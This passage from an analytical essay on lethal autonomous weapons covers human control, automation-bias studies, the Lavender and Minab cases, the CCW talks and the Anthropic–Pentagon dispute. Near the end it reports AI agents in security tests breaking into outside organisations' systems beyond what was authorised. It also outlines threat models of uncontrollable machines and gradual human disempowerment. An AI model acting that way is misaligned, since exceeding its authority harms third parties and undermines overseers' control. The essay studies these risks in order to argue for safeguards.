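The third step understates the commander's responsibility. If he knew that he couldn't predict the weapon's choices and sent it into a town anyway, we can blame him for taking that risk, as we would blame a man who let an untrained guard dog loose in a playground. The gap remains when the army tested the weapon thoroughly, the commander relied on it reasonably, and it still killed the wrong person. But a careful soldier can also make an honest mistake for which nobody deserves blame, and few people conclude that armies may not send soldiers. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that when the operator isn't at fault, responsibility may move to designers who failed to understand their own system.

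A person's approval doesn't close the responsibility gap if she had only ten seconds to decide and nothing to check the proposal against. Her name is on the order, but blaming her is unfair for the reason Sparrow gives in the commander's case. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone" because she absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled.

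Experiments suggest that the design of the approval step affects how responsible people are or feel. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that restricting the choices of people who oversee AI can make decisions safer and more accurate, but risks undermining their moral responsibility. Participants who had a choice divided responsibility between themselves, the AI and its developer, although most philosophers would say that the AI can't bear any. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), people who gave commands to a computer did not instinctively feel that they had caused the results. Neither study involved killing, so they are only weak evidence about how officers would react. But if officers react the same way, an approval button may weaken the hesitation and guilt that the conscience argument relies on.

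### Time to stop, and judgement of the attack

Irreversibility and inhumanity are reasons for different kinds of human involvement. Because a death can't be undone, someone needs enough time to notice a mistake, as Petrov had when he doubted his screen, and the power to stop the attack. That person doesn't need a view about whether the target deserves to be attacked. To address irreversibility, it is enough for a technician to notice ice on a sensor and switch the weapon off.

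The claim about inhumanity, as revised earlier to deal with the hard cases, is that somebody must judge on current information that there is enough reason for this attack. Having the power to stop the attack isn't enough. A supervisor who could have cancelled a strike but was watching another screen has not judged it. Conversely, an officer who deliberates for a day before launching a ballistic missile has judged the attack, but he can't call it off if the facts change while the missile is in the air.

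| Arrangement | Time and power to stop | Somebody judges this attack | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An officer examines and approves each target | Yes, until launch | Yes | Good if her information is current | To the officer, if she understands how the software chose |
| A supervisor watches and can veto | Only if she is alert and has enough seconds | Only the attacks she looks at | Mostly as good as the software | To the supervisor, if she had a real chance to act |
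| A commander sets limits on area, time and targets in advance | Before launch, and later only if she can recall the weapon | Yes, if she could justify attacking everyone it might select | Good while conditions stay as she expected | To the commander |
| An officer approves a long list in seconds | Hardly any time | No | Only as good as the software | To a name on a form |
| Nobody is involved after activation, and nobody set limits | No | No | Only as good as the software | To whoever deployed it, for doing so |

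Lawyers would normally class the weapon in the third row as autonomous and the software in the fourth as decision support under human control. But the third arrangement can meet both requirements in open sea or empty desert, and the fourth does not meet either of them in any setting. The Holy See also holds that supervision in name only does not count as human control.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders draw up "advance control directives" before deploying an autonomous system, so that they remain responsible for actions too fast for them to follow. Patients do something similar when they write down which treatments doctors may give them if they become unconscious. Such directives help less in a town, where the commander can't foresee whom the weapon will encounter.

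Vetoes have a different weakness, because the person holding one may miss the rare case that calls for it. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for rare double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after half an hour. A person supervising reliable software has the same dull task of watching for rare events. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people on friendly aircraft. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute these accidents partly to faults in the automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

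### What people do with a machine's advice

Having a person approve each target is only as useful as that person's ability to disagree with the machine. Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion when they reject good advice because a machine gave it.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulations of drone warfare, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers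 reminded participants that a mistake could kill children, but didn't tell them that the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

| Result | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

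The online participants would have done better by tossing a coin whenever the robot disagreed with them. The robot's appearance made little difference, since even a plain machine that answered in a text box changed 65.1 percent of identifications. But participants were less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", so they weren't indifferent to killing.

Changing one's mind in this situation can be reasonable. Participants were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, and nobody told them how often they or the robot had been right. If the robot had been the better observer, they should have listened to it. But their assumption that it was competent is worrying, because it had given them no evidence of that and had introduced itself as fallible. Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not meant to model real military targeting.

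Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, a task closer to a soldier's job. (Lauren Kahn is not Leonard Kahn, the philosopher who defended Restrictionism.) Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In some rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23 percent of those rounds.

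People who knew a little about AI were the most easily swayed. The predicted probability of switching after an AI's advice was 29 percent in the middle of the familiarity scale, compared with 19 percent for the least familiar and 22 percent for the most familiar. These figures measure influence more than error, because some of the advice people followed was correct. Participants switched most often when the advice came from a human analyst whom the researchers described as thoroughly trained and tested. When the adviser was still in training, they trusted the AI more than the person.

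The newest study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the survey group in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials.

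The totals behind these percentages appear to include every easy round with an AI adviser. (With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 such rounds, and the study counts 516.) If so, the 45 percent includes rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right, so there was no advice to reject. A model restricted to the relevant rounds is more informative about wrong advice, and it estimates the probability of following it at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the two surveys were three years apart and the cadets differed from the public in other ways, such as being better at the task during practice.

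Even the public's 18 percent is far below the reversal rates in the drone simulation. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 18 percent also covers rounds in which the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer. But much of the gap probably arises because the public could still check the aircraft's wings, while the drone operators had only a fading memory to rely on. An officer may catch many of the machine's errors if she can look at the evidence herself, but she probably won't if she sees only the machine's conclusion.

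People seem more resistant to a machine's moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, found that participants often questioned the machine's moral understanding, and none reported following it blindly. This offers limited reassurance, because a targeting program rarely gives moral advice. It may instead identify a building as a naval base, and an officer who believes that will see little moral reason to object to a strike.

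### Lavender

Israel's army has used a program called Lavender in Gaza to help find suspected fighters. In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

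Kahn and colleagues say the claim that people had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". Relying on later reporting by *The Washington Post*, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. The army has not released records that would let outsiders check these accounts.

If officers did approve each name in 20 seconds, they met neither requirement. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the decisions trace back to a commander more clearly, because somebody chose how sure the army had to be. But a commander who accepts a 10 percent error rate has made a decision about a list. He hasn't judged whether there is enough reason to attack any particular man on it, or checked who else is in the house that evening. If the army's account is right and analysts did examine each target, they may have done what is required, and the remaining questions are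 about how many civilian deaths they accepted.

Even with 37,000 names on the list, no one had to hurry. At 20 seconds each, one officer would need about 206 hours to review them. At an hour each, 100 analysts working eight hours a day would need about 46 days. An army at war may choose not to wait that long.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to the American broadcaster KEYT.

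Two American officials told The Intercept in March that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). In July, the Associated Press (2026) wrote that the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. By October it still had not published the report, and sources told The Straits Times that Pentagon officials wanted to wait until after the November elections. Almost everything known about the software's role therefore comes from unnamed officials.

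The origin of the mistake is fairly clear. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Washington Post (2026) worked out from satellite images that builders had added separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an analyst noticed some of the changes in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which went on listing the site as military.

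Reports differ on what the software did. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites Bloomberg's sources, who said some staff relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* quotes CNN's sources, who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency".

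According to Bloomberg, staff failed to check because no warning appeared, a form of automation bias that the West Point experiment couldn't measure. According to CNN, the machine's warning was correct, and people overrode it because they were in a hurry. Both accounts may be true of different people or different programs. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace that would have encouraged either failure.

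The New Indian Express points out that none of this reporting establishes that an AI chose the school by itself, and the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack. So Minab is a case of human authority giving the victims very little protection, not of a machine deciding to kill. If the accounts are right, people judged that there was enough reason to attack a naval base, but nobody judged whether to attack the place as it was in 2026. The missiles apparently went where the officers intended, so the proximal tracking was excellent, but the operation didn't respond to the most important fact, which was that the target was a school.

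A building doesn't move, so planners would probably have lost little by taking another day to check a ten-year-old entry, unless they feared that ships or crews would leave. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Hindustan Times also reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Neither conclusion depends on how large a part AI played.

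Tracing is harder because, according to an official who spoke to KEYT's reporters, the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. An analyst used the wrong system, others didn't correct the database, planners didn't look again, and somebody approved the strike. Each might say the next person should have caught the error. Minab could therefore come close to a responsibility gap even though people were involved at every stage. But if CNN's sources are right, whoever chose to skip the warnings bears a large share of the blame, and the public can't identify that person mainly because the Pentagon has kept its report secret.

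More automation might have saved the children. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and refer any anomalies to a person. Neither irreversibility nor inhumanity is a reason to oppose this, since the software would only give people more grounds to stop an attack. The software would help only if those people had time to act on its findings.

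### Testing whether approval works

An army can test whether its officers examine proposed targets before approving them. Airport security software tests baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A targeting headquarters could similarly mix invented targets, such as a school still labeled as a military site, into the real proposals. If an officer approved one, the headquarters would remove it before it reached a weapon.

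Suppose officers catch 10 of 50 planted errors, or one in five. If 30 of every thousand real proposals from the software are wrong, approval would prevent about six wrongful attacks, assuming the real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones. The army could test whether officers catch more errors when they have twice as long for each target, or when they must record their own assessment before seeing the software's. It would also find out how many correct proposals they reject.

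Officers who catch almost none of the planted errors aren't judging the attacks, even if the procedure requires them to. The army has then delegated the decision in practice, and the case for restricting autonomous weapons also applies to its targeting software. The army could give officers fewer targets to review and better evidence, but that would slow its attacks, and a commander facing an invasion might find the delay very damaging.

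## How governments, militaries and companies have applied the two reasons

Most governments want international rules on autonomous weapons, and in public they argue mainly about whether the weapons can obey the law of war and whether that law needs additions. Of the main participants, only the Holy See relies on both irreversibility and inhumanity. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, relies on inhumanity. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes his warning that letting fully autonomous weapons kill would be "crossing a moral red line". The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in such weapons, for a reason that depends on how good the models are.

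### The Martens clause

The legal provision closest to the claim about inhumanity is the Martens clause. It takes its name from Friedrich Martens, a Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Later treaties repeat it, including the preamble to the CCW. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of principles that derive from established custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience". An argument from the clause to a ban would run:

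1. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the clause applies to them.
2. The principles of humanity, or the public conscience, require a person to judge each attack.
3. The clause makes that requirement binding even though no treaty contains it.
4. Weapons that kill without such a judgement are therefore already unlawful.

Lawyers disagree most about the third step. On the narrowest reading, the clause only confirms that customary law still applies when treaties are silent. On a middle reading, states should also interpret unclear rules humanely. Humanity and public conscience are sources of law in their own right only on the broadest reading.

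The International Court of Justice could have chosen between these readings in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The British government had argued that the clause supplied no rule against the weapons, so their opponents needed to find one in customary law. Judge Shahabuddeen thought in his dissent that the clause could supply such a rule. The Court called the clause an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology, but did not settle how much it could do alone. It also could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. Since the clause did not produce a clear ban on nuclear weapons, it is unlikely to produce one on a drone that attacks only enemy soldiers.

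The second step is also open to dispute. Someone who believes autonomous weapons would spare civilians can appeal to the principles of humanity too, and the surveys described earlier show how much public opinion depends on what people are told about the weapons' accuracy. The clause is more useful to diplomats who want a new treaty than to lawyers who want to prove the weapons are already illegal.

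### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The CCW's expert group spent three years drafting "elements of an instrument", the possible contents of an agreement that might or might not be binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to diplomats preparing the November conference. He listed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, a statement that international humanitarian law applies to them, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

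The GGE on LAWS's draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), mentions neither dignity nor irreversibility. It repeats the Martens clause, and the closest it comes to dignity is its call for "due regard for ethical considerations" in the chain of command. The adopted version omits the reference to ethics, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Neither that account nor in den Bosch's presentation mentions dignity or irreversibility.

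The draft does contain measures that someone worried about irreversibility would want. It says states should be able to deactivate the weapons in time or build them to disable themselves. States should also limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. These measures resemble the rules that the earlier example of a shared software fault supported, although the draft justifies them as ways to comply with the law. In den Bosch said the adopted text still specifies how people are to exercise control, but its wording may differ from the draft's.

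Other provisions disappeared late in the talks. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on removing references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Weeks earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had called such requirements essential to meaningful human control. In den Bosch himself removed a paragraph that Austria said dealt with manufacturing. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties.

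On the last day, in den Bosch said that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. He also explained that "specific group of targets" in the definition means a grouping that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon still counts as autonomous if they give it only a category and it determines which objects in that category to attack. The experts did not mention dignity, but their distinction matters to the dignity argument because it is roughly the difference between an officer who has judged an attack on particular people and one who has approved a description that anybody might match.

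States also disagree about what they agreed to. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing law and doesn't require constant direct control. It also said the text should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Austria, which regretted the last-minute deletions, told the preparatory meeting that the text should now be the basis for negotiating a binding instrument.

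### The November conference

At the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, the CCW's 128 parties gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’* reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews. Because the CCW works by consensus, a single state can still block a binding one.

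This is more than the previous review conference achieved in 2021, when the parties agreed only to ten days of further discussion. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for that outcome. After the 2026 conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

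Thöni expects it to become clear over the next two years which weapons states can forbid "according to international humanitarian law" and which they can regulate. If the group considers only that law, it will have no reason to forbid a weapon that reliably attacks only lawful targets, even though the dignity argument is about such weapons.

**The United States** wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, which relays a Newsweek report, describes the American working paper of 4 November. In it, the United States argued that existing law already covers these weapons, that states can update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that nothing shows autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate. It added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, so obstructing responsible innovation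 would defeat the CCW's humanitarian purpose. This is the efficiency objection, and it has the weakness described earlier, since a better sensor or guidance system can protect civilians without selecting the target.

The claim that non-binding rules are easier to update is reasonable, but a government can also abandon them more easily when waiting for a person to decide starts to put it at a disadvantage.

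**Russia** told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons have large advantages, including for compliance with the law of war. It accepted that people must keep control of these weapons, but wanted each state to choose the form of control. The requirement would then require very little, because a state could count a supervisor who never has time to intervene as human control. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings in November.

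**Israel** also opposed binding rules. In earlier CCW sessions, its diplomats suggested that autonomous weapons might comply with the law better than soldiers. All three governments therefore defend the weapons by their expected results, but none has published a comparison with well-equipped soldiers to support the claim.

**States that want a treaty** don't all give the same reason. Austria told the September meeting that people must always remain in control, but it mostly stressed urgency and the risk that countries would interpret the law differently. Both are good reasons for common rules, but neither is a reason for a person to make the decision to kill.

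### How many states want binding rules

Published counts range from about 50 to 163 states, mainly because they measure different things. The largest comes from an October vote at the UN General Assembly, where 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on rules, according to *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, an AFP report in the Times of Israel. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China.

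| States | What they supported | Who reported it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | A resolution calling for negotiations on rules | The Times of Israel, 16 November 2026 |
| 130 | A legally binding instrument | Stop Killer Robots, as quoted by Vesti.bg, mid-November 2026 |
| More than 100 | New law, at the review conference | Antena 3, 21 November 2026 |
| Nearly 100 | Swift adoption of a binding treaty | The News International, 21 November 2026 |
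| 76 (70 of them CCW parties) | Moving to negotiations on a binding instrument | Human Rights Watch, 7 September 2026 |
| At least 50 | A strict timetable for agreeing binding rules | WGCU, 16 November 2026 |

A state can vote for negotiations without promising to accept a binding result, or want a binding result without accepting a deadline. The conference figures also cover only participating states. Support for starting negotiations has grown. Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 42 states that declared themselves ready to start negotiations in September 2025, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by August 2026.

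Reports contradict each other on some countries. WGCU lists France and Germany among the states that want a timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them among those that prefer a non-binding agreement. China abstained in October, but Antena 3 includes it among the countries that expressed support for or openness to a new protocol in November.

A majority of states can't adopt a treaty within the CCW. They could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster bombs, but the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons might not join.

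### The Red Cross

The ICRC wants a binding treaty with two additions to the experts' text. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The remaining weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose effects their users can't predict.

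The paper defends these rules mainly by citing the risk of unlawful killing. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire weapons built to target people. The limit on objects has a similar basis, since a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon, whereas a tank remains a military target.

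Better software could weaken the argument about recognising surrender, but not the worry about who acquires the weapons. The ICRC nevertheless proposes a prohibition "in all circumstances", which is easier to justify if some objection remains even when the software works. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law blog, makes one such objection, that the targeting of people by machines crosses a moral line. It also objects that the person who authorised the system never has to "look the killing in the eye", though the same is true of a submarine officer who launches a missile. The post combines the conscience argument with a rejection of talk about acceptable risk.

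The proposed rules don't match the dignity argument exactly. They would allow a weapon that searches for and attacks tanks, although tanks have crews, and forbid one that attacks a company of enemy soldiers in empty desert, where a commander could have justified attacking all of them. But soldiers can apply the rules easily. An officer usually knows whether a weapon's target profile describes a vehicle or a person, but may find it much harder to say whether her judgement covers everyone the weapon could select.

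### The Holy See's paper

The Holy See submitted its position paper, dated 19 November, to the review conference. According to Vatican News, the paper is based on the contrast *Magnifica Humanitas* draws between calculation and moral judgement, and repeats the rule against entrusting irreversible decisions to artificial systems.

Like Heyns, the Holy See's paper also separates compliance with international humanitarian law from the prior question of whether anyone may delegate lethal force at all. It argues that compliance is necessary but doesn't settle that question. It cites the Martens clause to support the view that conduct can be contrary to the public conscience even if no rule expressly prohibits it. The American and Russian positions don't address whether lethal force may be delegated at all.

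The Holy See also draws on the conscience argument. In *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, the journalist Daniel Payne quotes its claim that delegating decisions to kill separates decision-makers from the "human cost of conflicts". The paper adds that peace after a conflict depends partly on how the two sides fought.

The paper is more exact about human control than the encyclical. It requires that people have a real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse to use force. When operations move too fast for that, their supervision is nominal and doesn't count as control. By this standard, an officer who has 20 seconds for each name does not have control, even though the law might call her the decision-maker. The Holy See also wants control to continue when communications deteriorate. Under this rule, a drone would probably have to break off its attack when jamming cut the link to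 its pilot, although coping with jamming is one of the main military reasons for autonomy.

The Holy See proposes a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons until states conclude a binding agreement. It would prohibit weapons that select people as targets or are likely to cause accidental casualties. The second prohibition goes further than the ICRC's proposals. It would forbid a weapon expected to kill one bystander even if soldiers would otherwise kill ten, and on a literal reading it might cover an interceptor whose debris could fall on a town. Such a strict rule fits the absolute reading of the encyclical and, like that reading, is hard to defend when the alternative is many more deaths.

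### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of 2012, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". An American government paper of 2018 explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, so the right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. People must judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it by hand or approve each target.

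The directive therefore doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons that kill people. It makes them pass through extra steps:

- Before formal development begins, three senior officials must approve the weapon, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
- Testers must check that it works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- It must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before going on.
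- Senior officials must approve it again before troops receive it.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The policy doesn't apply to mines.

These steps partly address irreversibility, because they make faults more likely to be detected and limit how long they can continue. They do much less to address inhumanity. A commander who carefully chose a district and released a well-tested weapon to hunt fighters there for a day might well have used an appropriate level of judgement in the Pentagon's sense, but she would not have judged whether there was enough reason for any particular attack. By contrast, America's pledge on nuclear launch reserves the final decision for a person.

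The Pentagon's latest public revision of the directive dates from January 2023 and was still in force in the spring of 2026. The policy around it has shifted, however. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces that they "must more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into planning and tactics, as Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports. Congress requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, and notice of any waiver. These laws let legislators see how officials interpret "appropriate", but don't define the word.

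### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hegseth also wanted AI suppliers to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations failed, Hegseth had the Pentagon designate the company a supply chain risk, which excluded Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon.

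Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* and PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article critical of the company. Neither article attributes to Anthropic the view that a machine's decision to kill would be wrong however well the machine performed. On the reliability argument alone, Anthropic could lift its restriction on this use once its models were good enough, which the Holy See could never accept. Reliability matters more when nobody can reverse a mistake, which justifies a higher standard of testing but not a permanent refusal.

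The government replied that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. Officials also said they could not be sure Claude would perform a lawful task when commanders needed it. They cited its refusal of some requests from government users, including ones about threat assessments and intercepted material describing violence, and a disagreement between the two sides over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

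Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk mainly by hostile or malicious conduct, and she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement law, whose broader definition covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system's operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as explaining that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". He held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not to punish its advocacy.

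Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product. At the end of September, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, while Lin's order against the broader restrictions also remained in effect.

The dispute was about who may impose a restriction, and neither court had to decide whether a machine may select people to kill. Both sides had a point. A commander who orders a crime can't easily remove a refusal that the supplier has trained into the model, so the supplier's restriction might provide some of the protection that soldiers' refusals used to. That weakens the earlier objection that such a commander could have rules built into a weapon removed. But voters can't dismiss a company's managers, and a model that declines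 a lawful task in the middle of a battle may get people killed. A legislature could write the restriction into law, which would answer the Pentagon's complaint about private companies and bind every supplier equally.

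## From weapons to other high-stakes automated systems

Claude and similar models mostly do office work, such as editing records, booking travel and helping officials sort applications. Some of this work affects people's lives in ways that nobody can undo. If irreversibility and inhumanity are good reasons to keep people in charge of decisions to kill, they may also be reasons to keep people in charge of some civilian decisions.

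### Wiener's warning about fast machines

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) considered a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it finishes. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

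Later writers often quote only the end of this sentence, as a warning about giving machines the wrong goal. The beginning limits the warning to machines that nobody can stop in time. Wiener thought an off switch would not be enough, because an operator who doesn't know what the machine is doing won't know when to switch it off. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense what position his body is in.

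One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible. It may bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The factory isn't especially fast, and the owner could have stopped it at any time if he had known he needed to. Wiener also expected that learning machines might one day push the button in a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games, and a machine that had learned to win on points might destroy the country it was meant to defend.

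Wiener's warning applies to power grids and stock trading as much as to weapons. People can respond by getting the machine's purpose exactly right or by keeping the ability to intervene. The second is usually safer, because people are bad at stating exactly what they want. But neither option requires a person to make each decision. If a machine had the right purpose, Wiener's warning would be no objection to letting it act alone.

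### Agents that ask before they act

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as sending emails, changing files or spending money. Developers have published rules that tell agents to ask a person before taking some of these actions. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be especially careful about destructive actions, because pausing for a person's confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before one. OpenAI trained Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, to ask users before completing a purchase or sending an email.

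Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions makes approval practical. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which ten can't be undone. A person who spends a minute on each action could check those ten in ten minutes. Checking all 1,000 would take almost 17 hours, and the person would probably stop paying attention long before the end.

However, the agent has to recognise which ten actions are irreversible. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, but the agent may not know whether one does. An email can't be taken back once somebody has read it. Small changes to a database may be reversible one at a time but impossible to untangle a month later. If the agent fails to recognise one irreversible action in fifty, then about once every five days it will take one without asking.

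A worse problem is that an agent may not follow the rules at all. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* refers to several recent incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly.

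The incidents show that an instruction to stay within limits can fail, and an instruction to ask for approval could fail in the same way. If a test is wrongly configured, an agent may also mistake a real system for part of the exercise, and it would then have no reason to ask for approval. Both companies were testing hacking ability, so the incidents don't show how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary office work.

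Irreversible actions therefore need protection that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. A company can keep backups that its agents have no permission to delete, and a bank can hold large transfers for a day and require a second employee to release them. Such measures can also make an irreversible action reversible, which is often better than asking a tired employee to approve it. But they slow work down, and companies competing on speed will be tempted to drop them.

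### Reversible steps that add up

An approval rule for irreversible actions is no protection against a loss that builds up through reversible ones. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over their societies without any machine seizing power. In outline:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human labour and thought.
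2. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both sources of influence weaken.
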